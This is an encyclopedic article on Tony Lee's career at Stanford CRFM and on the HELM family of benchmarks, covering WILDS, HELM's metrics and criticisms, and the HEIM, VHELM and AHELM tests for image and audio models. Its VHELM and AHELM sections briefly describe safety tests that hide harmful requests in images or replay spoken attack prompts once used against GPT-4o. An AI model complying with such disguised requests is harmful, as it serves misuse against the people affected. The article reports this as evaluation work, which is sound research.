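# Tony Lee and the evaluation of foundation models at Stanford

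## Tony Lee's career and role at Stanford

Tony Lee is an engineer and researcher who worked at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and was one of three lead authors of HELM, a public system for testing language models. Lee later worked on similar tests for image, vision-language and audio models, and then on ways of evaluating robots. Nearly all of this was teamwork, with 50 authors on the original HELM paper, and author lists are the main evidence of Lee's part in these projects.

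A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The same language model might summarise news stories and screen comments for abuse. This breadth makes foundation models hard to assess, because a good result on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests and scoring rules for comparing models. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023), Lee and three co-authors objected that developers choose different benchmarks, so outsiders cannot easily compare their models. They gave the example of a moderation tool that could censor people from marginalised communities because it cannot tell an offensive use of a word from a satirical one.

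People tend to work on whatever gets measured, so whoever writes a widely used benchmark has some influence over what developers try to improve. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) that benchmarks "encode values and priorities". Lee co-wrote the paper at CRFM, which is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

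### Telling one Tony Lee from another

Several researchers and executives share the name, and automatic listings mix them up. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025) under the same Tony Lee as a paper on teaching with extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The teaching paper is by someone else, but the first is probably by the Lee of HELM, because its authors include Pang Wei Koh and Huaxiu Yao, who had both written papers with him before. Shared co-authors are weaker evidence than an address, however.

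HELM, the earlier WILDS benchmark and the robotics paper *RoboReward* all give the same Stanford contact address for Lee, so the same person worked on all three. Lee's GitHub page is consistent with this, since it pins the code for HELM and WILDS and shows that Lee belongs to the two organisations that host it.

### From software companies to Stanford

Most of Lee's job titles and dates come from a single undated profile, The Org's *Tony Lee*. According to the profile, Lee started with a software engineering internship, then worked at the data-analytics company Platfora, and then at Workday, which sells software for finance and personnel departments. At Workday, Lee rose from software development engineer to senior software development engineer. The profile then lists Lee as "R&D Scientist and Engineer" at Stanford HAI from June 2021 to September 2023.

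The HELM paper supports the Stanford part of this, since it was released in November 2022, within those dates, and lists Lee at CRFM and HAI. The start date is less certain, because a March 2021 version of the WILDS paper already gives Lee a Stanford address, three months before the HAI post supposedly began. Perhaps Lee had an earlier tie to the university, or perhaps the profile is slightly wrong.

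There is no record of how Lee came to join the group of Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who directs CRFM. WILDS shows that they were working together by March 2021, but not who approached whom or whether the project led to Lee's job.

### WILDS

WILDS is a benchmark of how well models perform when real-world data differ from their training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train a model on one half and test it on the other. The two halves are very similar, so the test makes the model look better than it is. A hospital that buys a tumour detector, for example, will use it on its own patients and slides, which may look different from anything in the training set.

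*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital, one camera or one region of the world. The mixture is written P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the data from domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the total. These shares differ between training and test data. In domain generalization, the model is tested on domains that were absent from training. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training but some were rare, and *WILDS* typically scores the model on the domain where it does worst.

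One of the datasets shows why the worst case matters. The model must assign each satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a school. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In the team's example, a model gets 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and WILDS uses the lower figure as the model's score. An average over all images would have hidden most of the gap, because the dataset has far more images from the Americas than from Africa.

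Existing techniques for dealing with such shifts did not consistently beat standard training, which minimises the average error, according to the team's July 2021 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog. The team chose the WILDS datasets partly because models did badly on them. It also looked at data from autonomous driving and policing, and left out cases where performance didn't fall much or where something other than distribution shift explained the disparity. So WILDS is good evidence that large drops happen in important applications, but poor evidence of how common they are.

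Sagawa (2020) announced the first version of WILDS, with seven datasets, in *WILDS v1.0 Release* on 14 December 2020. The March 2021 paper covered eight datasets and lists Lee eleventh of 23 authors, with Liang last. WILDS had ten datasets by the time the team presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

Lee had a larger role in the follow-up, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2021), which lists Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Lee and Irena Gao as equal first contributors. It examined whether unlabelled data could close the gap. Labels are expensive because a person has to look at each photo and write down the species or mark the tumour, while raw photos accumulate for free. Hundreds of thousands of wildlife cameras are in use worldwide, but experts have labelled images from only a small subset.

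The team added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, which made each of them between three and thirteen times larger. It left the labelled data and the scoring rules exactly as they were, so that anyone could compare results with and without the extra material. Then it tried three families of methods:

- training the model to ignore differences between domains;
- self-training, where the model's own guesses on unlabelled examples serve as labels;
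- pre-training on the unlabelled data before the real task begins.

All three had worked in earlier studies on some artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. On WILDS, many of the methods did no better than training on the labelled data alone. The only clear gains came on tumour detection and the satellite task. The methods that succeeded there relied heavily on data augmentation, or making altered copies of the training images, and nobody has equally good ways of altering a sentence or a molecule. Results on convenient tests turned out to be a poor guide to results on realistic ones, which is a good reason to test methods widely before believing a claim of progress.

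### Engineer, graduate researcher, and the question of Meta

Lee seems to have held an engineering title at Stanford only until September 2023, though people still describe Lee as a Stanford research engineer. After that, The Org lists Lee as a graduate student researcher under Liang in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It also says Lee is "presently" a senior research engineer in Meta's generative AI division. It describes both roles in the present tense and gives no dates for either.

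The papers suggest that Lee was at Stanford until at least early 2026. *RoboReward*, a January 2026 paper on scoring robots' attempts at tasks, gives Lee's affiliation as Stanford and lists Lee first among the core contributors (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). This is the most recent first-hand statement of where Lee works. Lee could still have a job at Meta, since authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the research, and a student can hold a company post for part of a degree. However, the only source for the Meta job is the profile site, which is undated.

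There is a little evidence from after January. Exceeds AI, a company whose software summarizes programmers' public code, lists contributions by Lee from October 2024 to March 2026. The automated summary is uniformly positive, so its list of tasks is more useful than its praise. Lee contributed to two projects. In HELM, Lee added models and datasets, many of them for audio, and a measure of how often models refuse unsafe spoken requests. In Marin, an open project for building foundation models, Lee set up ways to run several test suites, including HELM, on the models the project trains. The last entry, from March 2026, is a trial run of non-mathematical tests on a small Qwen model. Marin is open to outsiders, so this work doesn't establish who employed Lee. Lee's position since then is unclear.

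The profile contradicts itself most plainly on Lee's education. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of California, San Diego, a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, and a Stanford master's degree in artificial intelligence that is still in progress. People do not usually finish a doctorate and then start a master's in a related subject at the same university. It is more likely that Lee was still a student when someone compiled the profile, and that the doctorate is either unfinished or a mistake. Calling Lee "Dr Lee" on this basis would be unwise.

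### Liang, Bommasani and Mai

Percy Liang appears as a collaborator at every stage. Liang was last author on both WILDS papers, a position that usually marks the senior researcher in this field, then a lead author of HELM alongside Lee, and then a senior co-author on *RoboReward*. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang* lists Liang as associate professor of computer science, director of CRFM and senior fellow at HAI, with a first degree from MIT and a doctorate from Berkeley. It describes Liang's current aims as making foundation models more accessible through open source and more understandable through rigorous benchmarking. The second aim also fairly describes Lee's work.

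Liang has long pressed for research that others can rerun. On the personal website *Percy Liang*, Liang describes CodaLab Worksheets, a platform that keeps the full history of an experiment from raw data to final result, and invites potential collaborators to join Marin. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists a 2023 paper on testing text-to-image models, with Lee as first author, among the outputs of Liang's AI2050 fellowship.

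Lee's later move from language models to robotics also has roots in this early period. Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Sergey Levine of Berkeley, who co-authored the WILDS papers in 2021, are senior authors on *RoboReward* and on RoboArena, a 2025 project for comparing robots. Lee is third author on RoboArena, according to Stanford University's list of Liang's publications.

Rishi Bommasani was the third lead author of HELM. The same three people wrote a shorter journal article about it in 2023, with Bommasani's name first, and wrote the policy brief with Daniel Zhang. Bommasani researches the effects of AI on society. A 2024 speaker biography on the conference site Sched lists Bommasani as Society Lead at CRFM, close to finishing a doctorate under Liang and the linguist Dan Jurafsky. Bommasani has since measured the companies as well as their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency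 Index*, Liang and Bommasani (2025) and their co-authors report that developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Lee's publications focus much more on building and running the tests.

Yifan Mai's work is the most similar to Lee's. Like Lee, Mai came to Stanford from industry, after working at Google on the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow and at the online-course company Coursera. In 2022 Mai was one of the many HELM co-authors with no special mark beside their names. By April 2025, according to SCAI's *Yifan MAI* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore, Mai was a research engineer at CRFM and the lead maintainer of HELM's code.

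Lee and Mai kept publishing together. Stanford University's profile of Mai lists the text-to-image paper, and Stanford CRFM's *Blog Posts* has a May 2024 article on testing vision-language models, with Lee as first author and Mai as second. In 2025 both co-wrote MedHELM, a version of HELM for medical tasks. Because of Mai's title, people have sometimes credited HELM's upkeep to Lee or its founding to Mai. Lee was a lead author at the start and was still adding to the code in January 2026, but by then Mai was responsible for maintaining it.

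## HELM's standardised tests of language models

Before HELM came out in November 2022, developers' tests of their language models overlapped very little. Liang and colleagues found that previously published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. A scenario is a use case defined by a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. Each scenario is tested with a dataset.

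Some prominent models, such as Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test datasets in common in the papers that introduced them. Even when developers used the same dataset, their scores were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers had trained their model on the task beforehand, while others had only prompted theirs.

The 17.9% figure is slightly unfair to earlier developers, who could not have known which scenarios Stanford would pick. The T5 example doesn't have this problem, because it covers every dataset in the two papers.

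### One question, from scenario to score

A single question illustrates HELM's procedure. The scenario is the anatomy part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The task is to choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The dataset marks homeostasis as correct.

The next step, adaptation, turns a test item into a prompt for the model. HELM's software writes a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, then five solved questions, then the test question with its options lettered A to D, and then the word "Answer:". The solved questions show the model what kind of reply to give. The software also turns off randomness in the model's output and limits the reply to one token, which is a word or a piece of one, so the correct reply here is "D".

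A metric is a rule that scores the output. Here the rule is exact match, so "D" earns a point and anything else earns nothing. The software does this for up to 1,000 questions in a scenario, repeats the run with three different sets of solved questions, and averages the results.

The same questions also serve for other metrics. To measure robustness, the software makes small changes such as typos, and to measure fairness it makes changes such as rewriting the text in another dialect. The model's score is its worst result across the versions, so it has to get all of them right. Calibration is about whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The software sorts the answers into ten equal groups by how much probability the model gave them, and then computes

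ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i, n is the total, pᵢ is the average probability and aᵢ is the share of correct answers. If a model is 90% confident in one group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.3. In the paper's illustrative figures for anatomy, accuracy is 0.571, robustness 0.551, fairness 0.524 and calibration error 0.221.

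### Design and early findings

The first version of HELM had 16 core scenarios, covering question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other classification tasks. It used seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Most earlier benchmarks measured accuracy separately from properties such as toxicity, which made trade-offs between them difficult to see. A further 26 scenarios covered particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

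The team ran 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems with some models prevented full coverage. The evaluation took 4,939 runs and about 17 million queries. The team spent $38,001 on commercial models and used roughly 19,500 GPU hours to run open ones.

Liang and colleagues listed 25 findings. These are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but a few show what the design could detect.

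HELM's clearest finding was the benefit of instruction tuning, or training a model with human feedback to do what people ask. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the more accurate model in over 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic's model ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, although it was a tenth the size of Microsoft and NVIDIA's largest model. The evidence was thin, however, because the only other instruction-tuned models tested were some smaller ones from OpenAI.

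Accuracy scores alone would have missed two other results. Accurate models were usually robust too, but there were some bad exceptions. Microsoft and NVIDIA's model was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the software altered the text. On BBQ, a test of social bias, only the three most accurate models leaned towards the prejudices found in wider society when the text left the answer open. The other models leaned the other way.

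### What Lee did

According to the appendix on contributions in the HELM paper (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023), Lee "managed and ran all experiments" and built the core infrastructure for running them. Lee also added support for most of the models, led the work on constructing prompts and cutting them to length, and co-designed the system that alters test questions to measure robustness and fairness. Lee wrote the toxicity metrics and one of the toxicity scenarios, and contributed to another.

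The appendix credits others with some of this work too, including Jue Wang for running the evaluations of open models and Yifan Mai for core infrastructure. Liang designed the basic division into scenarios, adaptation and metrics and wrote the first version of the code. Bommasani led the writing and wrote most of the paper. Lee's best-documented contribution is therefore engineering and running the tests, and the paper's arguments about the purpose of benchmarks are weaker evidence of Lee's personal views.

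### Mean win rate

HELM produces a large grid of numbers for each model, and readers usually want one. A plain average is awkward because scenarios use different metrics. An exact-match score and a score for overlap with a reference summary are not in the same units. Instead HELM used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model drawn at random from those tested, averaged over scenarios. With N models and S scenarios,

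mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ (number of models beaten on the scenario) / (N − 1)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are tested on two scenarios. On the first, A beats B and C, and B beats C. On the second, B beats A and C, and A beats C. A and B each score 1 on one scenario and 0.5 on the other, so they tie with an average of 0.75. Then someone adds a fourth model, D.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean win rate without D | Mean win rate with D |
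|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.40 | – | 0.33 |

A now clearly leads B, though neither model has changed. D is worse than A on both scenarios, which gives A two extra wins, but it beats B on the first. The ranking therefore depends on which models are in the pool. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), a team of six that included Lee, acknowledged this in *HELM Lite*, where they introduced a smaller version of the benchmark, but they kept the measure because it works with different units.

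This happened in HELM's real results. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a 2023 analysis from IBM Research by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, found that the top two models, one of them from Cohere, swapped places depending on whether a smaller, weaker Cohere model was in the comparison. Companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, which gives the largest easy wins over the smaller ones. A developer could also gain this advantage deliberately by entering near-copies of its best model. In the example above, a copy of A that scored 0.79 and 0.59 would help A exactly as much as D does. Perlitz and colleagues did not expect anyone to cheat like this, but a benchmark should not reward it.

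Two HELM leaderboards from 2025, one for long documents and one for Arabic, report plain mean scores instead. A model's mean score doesn't change when someone adds a weak model, but it again combines results measured in different units.

### The case for public testing

Bommasani, Liang and Lee also made an arguably political case for HELM in *Language Models are Changing AI*, a post for the November 2022 release. They wrote that language models already powered products that reached billions of people, so people needed to know what the models could do and what risks they posed.

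The post favours having researchers outside the companies test every major model under the same conditions. It calls for norms that give researchers "adequate access in a responsible manner", but not for legislation. It also invites others to help choose the tests, which well-placed institutions have usually written.

The team released every prompt and model output along with the scores, so that a sceptic could look up the models' answers. In the post, the team also complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed how they did their instruction tuning. In the paper, the team asked developers to disclose whether test questions were in the training data and to state how they think others should evaluate their models.

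The Stanford HAI brief of February 2023, when HELM covered 34 models, argued for HELM to policymakers. It presents HELM as a form of public reporting that is most useful for models that are closed or widely used. Officials could use the results to understand what a model does and check whether its design serves human values.

HELM's results give some support to this. The brief's example of a moderation tool that silences marginalised people was hypothetical, but HELM did test models on detecting toxic comments. Meta's OPT, one of the better models overall, scored 50.1%, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy was nearly the same for comments mentioning Black people (51.3%) and white people (50.8%). When the software altered the comments slightly, accuracy fell to 8.8% for those mentioning Black people and 24.3% for those mentioning white people. An official considering such a tool would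 want to know about that gap, which the accuracy scores on the unaltered comments don't show.

Anyone could download and test OPT, an open model, but for closed models the team depended on the developers. Anthropic and Microsoft gave it access, and OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs gave it free credits. Google helped to fund the project, but the team couldn't get access to Google's PaLM. If testing is voluntary, a company that expects a poor result can decline, and norms seem a weak remedy for that.

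Lee signed both documents, so it is fair to say Lee publicly endorsed this position. They are joint statements, and readers cannot tell from either one which ideas were Lee's.

### Criticisms and later changes

#### Is one prompt for all models fair?

The HELM paper itself contains the most serious evidence against uniform prompts. The team tried several ways of posing multiple-choice questions, including the exam format described above, which puts all the options in one prompt. Another method presents each option separately and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, after correcting for how probable that option is on its own. On a set of elementary science questions, OPT scored 58.6% and Anthropic's model 55.8% with this second method. With the exam format, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%, a gap of almost 40 points.

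Liang and colleagues admitted that treating every model the same way raises fundamental questions about fairness. They argued that people should be able to talk to any model in the same ordinary way, without learning its quirks. That's a reasonable goal, but the resulting score reflects both the model's knowledge and how well the prompt suits it.

Chatbots made the problem more visible because they tend to give long replies when the software needs a short one. HELM Lite added a generic instruction for some of them to copy the format of the examples, which helped but did not fully solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following the instructions. Liang and colleagues argued that the penalty was justified because a program reading the output would need the right format. They also noted that some HELM Lite scores were lower than those the developers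 reported, and that the reason was hard to determine because developers often keep their prompts private.

#### Too few scenarios

Perlitz and colleagues tested how much HELM's ranking depended on its choice of scenarios. They took the results for 37 models and repeatedly drew 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. The rankings changed a good deal between draws. They concluded that, as HELM stood, "discussing the top model is pointless", although models several places apart were reliably different. They also thought three sets of solved questions were too few to represent all the prompts one might use.

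By contrast, HELM used more questions per scenario than it needed, since cutting the number tenfold left the ranking almost unchanged. Perlitz's team therefore proposed a procedure that first runs a few questions on each model, then runs more only on those that seem to be near the top. This reduced computation by a factor of up to 200, and HELM later adopted it.

HELM Lite cut the number of scenarios to ten, counting two versions of one dataset separately, and used one set of solved questions instead of three. If Perlitz's team is right, this should have made the rankings less stable. Its developers accepted that individual results would vary more and said that the overall results would "hopefully still be stable".

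HELM gained another way to reduce the cost of testing in 2025, when Stanford CRFM described a method based on the Rasch model, which is used in school testing. The Rasch model gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. Once the difficulties are known, the software can choose the questions that reveal most about a given language model instead of asking all of them, though this can't make up for scenarios missing from HELM. The team fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions.

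#### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the test questions and answers during training, in which case its score would partly measure memory. Liang and colleagues raised this problem but could do little about it, because they knew the training data for only a few models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. They marked the known cases and said that the effect on their results was largely unclear. An outside tester could probably not do much better without the developers' help. Publishing every prompt may slightly worsen the problem for future models, though most of the datasets were already public.

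Some later tests make it harder for a model to answer from its training data. The long-document leaderboard, for example, includes questions about novels in which the dataset's creators changed the names of the main characters.

#### Gaps in coverage

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" has a chapter on what HELM lacked. HELM tested models only in English and left out conversation and newer uses such as writing advertising copy. It had no metrics for user experience or for whether a model could give the source of a claim. The paper also raises doubts about some of the metrics HELM did have, because nobody had properly validated the measures of social bias and the toxicity scores came from an automated tool with known flaws.

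HELM Lite, a later version, filled some of these gaps by adding medicine, law and translation into English, but it measured only capabilities. It removed the robustness and fairness tests because their results had tracked accuracy closely. That was true on average, but it ignores the sharp drops that the first version had found. HELM Lite also removed calibration because companies no longer disclosed the probabilities for many newer models. Its developers left safety to a separate benchmark that they were developing with the industry group MLCommons.

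Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) presented a leaderboard with seven Arabic benchmarks in *HELM Arabic*. They produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came top. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although HELM publishes all the requests and responses, so others can check the result. The leaderboard excluded any model whose step-by-step "thinking" mode the team couldn't switch off, so the top-ranked model may not be the best one available.

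### HELM in 2026

The 2022 paper presented HELM as a "living benchmark" that would be continually updated, and the updates lasted about three and a half years. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026, as their time allows. The code and the leaderboards remain public, and the volunteers still accept bug fixes and support for notable new models. They will not add new results to the leaderboards, so models released since June are missing. Parts of the software may stop working as companies withdraw old models or change how outside programs connect to them.

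Some researchers still use HELM as a toolkit for their own benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's documentation page, lists ten papers that used it, including the critique by Perlitz's team and extensions to images and sound. One of the more specialised is MedHELM, the medical version that Lee and Mai co-wrote with many others. Medicine was only a small part of HELM Lite, tested with questions from US licensing exams. MedHELM has its own leaderboard, but a hospital that wanted to compare the newest models would probably have to run the tests itself.

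## Tests of image, vision-language and audio models

HELM could score most answers by comparing them with a correct one, such as the letter D. This doesn't work for a model that draws pictures, because many different images would suit the prompt "a red box next to a blue box". Sound raises the same problem, since two people might correctly describe a recording in different words. Between 2023 and 2025 Lee was first or joint first author on three benchmarks that extended HELM's approach to models that work with images or sound, each with a different scoring method.

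All three benchmarks kept HELM's scenarios, adaptation and metrics, and added a fourth part called the aspect, which is the quality being evaluated, such as reasoning, bias or safety. As in HELM, one dataset can serve several purposes. For example, the same image captions can test image quality in English and multilinguality in Hindi. The benchmarks relied mainly on prompts without the solved examples that HELM put before each question, since most ordinary users don't supply examples.

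### HEIM: people and software as judges of pictures

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023) introduced HEIM, a benchmark for models that generate images from written descriptions. Lee shares first authorship with Michihiro Yasunaga and Chenlin Meng. The team tested 26 models on 62 scenarios, covering 12 aspects: match to the prompt, image quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, multilinguality and efficiency. Earlier evaluations had covered only 11% of the possible pairs of model and aspect.

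For the more subjective questions, at least five crowdworkers rated each image on qualities such as how well it matched the description, how much it looked like a real photograph and how original it was. The team used software to measure speed, and also to assess bias and toxicity, for example by estimating the gender of the people shown or detecting nudity. For some aspects, the team used both human ratings and software. CLIPScore, for instance, uses a model called CLIP to estimate how well an image fits a text, and the team could compare its scores with the human ratings.

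Human and automatic scores often differed. Their correlation was 0.59 for photorealism, 0.42 for match to the prompt and 0.39 for aesthetics, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Even at 0.59, one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

The originality results show that an automatic metric can fail to capture the quality it is meant to measure. The metric checked for watermarks, and Adobe's GigaGAN ranked first because it almost never produced any. Human raters put GigaGAN near the bottom, with a win rate of 0.24. A watermark suggests copying, which is a legal risk, but checking for one doesn't measure whether a picture is dull.

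The raters also gave real photographs an average of 4.48 out of 5 for photorealism, while no model scored above 3. This comparison lets readers tell whether the models' low scores were due to poor images or harsh raters.

No model led on every aspect, partly because developers had trained their models for different purposes. In the win rates below, higher is better in every column, so 1.00 for gender bias means the least bias.

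| Model | Match to prompt | Photorealism | Originality | Gender bias | Toxicity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Openjourney v1 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| minDALL-E | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| GigaGAN | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 performed best overall, but it had one of the worst results for gender bias and did poorly in Hindi. Openjourney's training on artistic images made its pictures look original and unlike photographs. minDALL-E was the least biased and among the worst at following the prompt. Its low bias may be partly a side effect of this weakness, since the software classified gender from the pictures, which often didn't show what the prompt asked for.

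These scores are only of historical interest now, since the models are long out of date, but researchers are still working on who or what should judge pictures. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it too expensive to use at scale. They trained a small model to rate pictures, using ratings from a much larger model instead of from people. Across 11 benchmarks, it agreed with people better overall than earlier automatic judges.

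### VHELM: a return to right answers

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text, so many questions have a right answer again. Lee, Tu and colleagues made use of this in *VHELM* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December. Lee is the first of eleven authors and Liang is the last. They tested 22 models on 21 existing datasets covering nine aspects: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety.

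VHELM uses no human raters, which makes it cheaper and faster to run than HEIM. The team rewrote questions as multiple choice wherever it could, so that software could check for an exact match. For open-ended answers such as captions, it used a language model, Prometheus-Vision, as the judge. Prometheus-Vision compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5.

Again, no model led in every area. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest, with a mean win rate of 0.793. The team named bias and safety as its weak points, but the evidence on safety is limited. The safety test hid harmful requests in images, such as how to market a fake weight-loss pill. Software then checked the replies for toxic language, so a polite and useful marketing plan for the pill would presumably have passed. GPT-4o's share of toxic replies rounded to zero, as did most other models',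 so any ranking rests on tiny differences.

The paper is also inconsistent about robustness. Its introduction lists robustness among GPT-4o's weaknesses, but its results section says GPT-4o won every comparison. The second claim can't be right, because on one robustness test, which used sketches and unusual images, GPT-4o scored 81.5% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 88.6%.

The most useful finding was that smaller, cheaper versions of models did much worse on a bias test. The test shows a person and asks, for example, whether they are a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the right answer is that it's unclear. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got 58.7% right, while the smaller, faster Claude 3 Haiku got only 8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 91.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 74.0%. The team did not find such a large gap on the other aspects it tested. A company that tested the large model and then deployed the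 small one to save money could easily miss the drop.

### AHELM: what a transcript can and can't do

*AHELM* (Lee, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to audio-language models, which take recordings and text as input and produce text. Lee is first of nine authors, with Mai sixth and Liang last. The team tested 14 models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. AHELM's ten aspects are the same as VHELM's, except that audio perception replaces visual perception and emotion detection is new.

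Many of the tests ask for a transcript, and the metric is the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

Zero is perfect, and the rate can exceed 1 if a model adds a lot of text.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a mean win rate of 0.803. In the team's results, it ranked first in four aspects: audio perception, reasoning, emotion detection and robustness. The team also credits it with first place in multilinguality, but its results place Gemini third. Gemini's error rate in Italian was 1.11, compared with about 0.03 to 0.06 in the six other languages of the same test.

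Gemini was also much weaker on safety than OpenAI's audio models. AHELM counts how often a model refuses harmful spoken requests, which is a better measure than VHELM's check for toxic language. Gemini refused 53% of the requests, while OpenAI's models refused at least 96%. However, the requests came from an earlier attack on GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have fixed that weakness.

#### The three baselines

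The team added three simple baselines for comparison. Each uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the recording, then gives GPT-4o the transcript in a prompt. GPT-4o receives the words but not the tone of voice, music or background noise. Even so, one baseline ranked 6th of the 17 systems, ahead of nine of the 14 audio-language models.

This was partly because the specialised speech recognisers were very good at transcription. The baselines came second, third and fifth at transcribing speech over noise. They came close to last on knowledge, where many questions were about music. But some tests that were supposed to require listening could be passed using the words alone.

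MELD, a test in the emotion aspect, uses lines from the sitcom *Friends*, and the model must pick one of seven emotions. The three baselines took the top three places with scores of 54% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47%. A high score on MELD therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise emotion in a voice.

MUStARD tests whether a model can tell if a line from a sitcom is sarcastic. In one clip from *The Big Bang Theory*, Howard shows Penny a computer game and suggests she would think of nothing else if she joined. Penny replies, "I don't think I'll be able to stop thinking about it." Read as text, her reply could be sincere. The baselines fell to the lower half of the table, scoring 56% to 58%, and the best audio model scored 66%.

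The team concluded that sarcasm depends on tone and on who is speaking to whom. That is probably right, but two of the three speech recognisers used in the baselines also often cut off dialogue that contained long pauses. The third, Whisper, transcribed it in full and did no better, so bad transcripts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The audio models didn't do well either, given that random guessing would score 50%.

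#### PARADE and CoRe-Bench

The team found no existing test of whether audio models stereotype speakers, so it created PARADE. In one item, a voice asks, "Can you hand me that keyboard?" and the model must say whether the speaker is more likely to be a programmer or a typist. The right answer is "unclear". Each sentence comes in a male and a female voice, and the pairs of roles cover jobs and social status.

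The baselines scored about 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 32%. Gemini could have scored this low without stereotyping women, since a model that answered "programmer" for both voices would score zero even though the speaker's gender made no difference to its answer. The baselines' mistakes can't come from the sound of the voice, because GPT-4o only had the text. Comparing each model's answers to the male and female versions of a sentence would be a more direct test.

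The size of PARADE is uncertain. The revised paper of 2 September 2025 still gives two figures, 938 items in the text and 436 in a summary table. The appendix supports 938, since it reports 369 sentences about jobs and 100 about status, each in two voices. But its counts for the individual pairs of jobs add up to 389 sentences rather than 369, which would make the total 978. Nothing in the appendix supports 436, which looks like a mistake.

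CoRe-Bench, the other new dataset, tests reasoning over conversations. It has 2,290 questions about 2,082 artificial dialogues, which have two to five speakers each and total over 48 hours of audio. One language model wrote each dialogue around a question and two possible answers. A second model then tried to answer the question from the transcript, without the speakers' names, and the software discarded the dialogue if that model failed. A text-to-speech system voiced the rest.

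A typical question asks for the first speaker's favourite fruit. In the recording, the second speaker asks whether it is apple, and the first agrees and gives a reason. The dialogue must also mention another fruit, because in early versions a model could answer by picking the only fruit mentioned. About 9% of the questions cannot be answered from the recording, and they test whether a model makes up an answer.

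Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% right. OpenAI's latest full-size audio model in the test got 36%, mainly because it called far too many questions unanswerable and was right about only 12% of those. The same caution would help on PARADE, where "unclear" is always correct, and OpenAI's models did well there. Scores on both datasets seem to depend partly on how readily a model declines to guess, not only on its bias or reasoning.

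#### Gemini's gender gap

The paper's abstract singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro as unfair because it transcribed women's voices more accurately than men's on one dataset. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.01, and the main text gives 0.02. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The September revision keeps both figures, but 0.02 is correct, since the test statistic in the results (t = 2.30 with 130 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.023.

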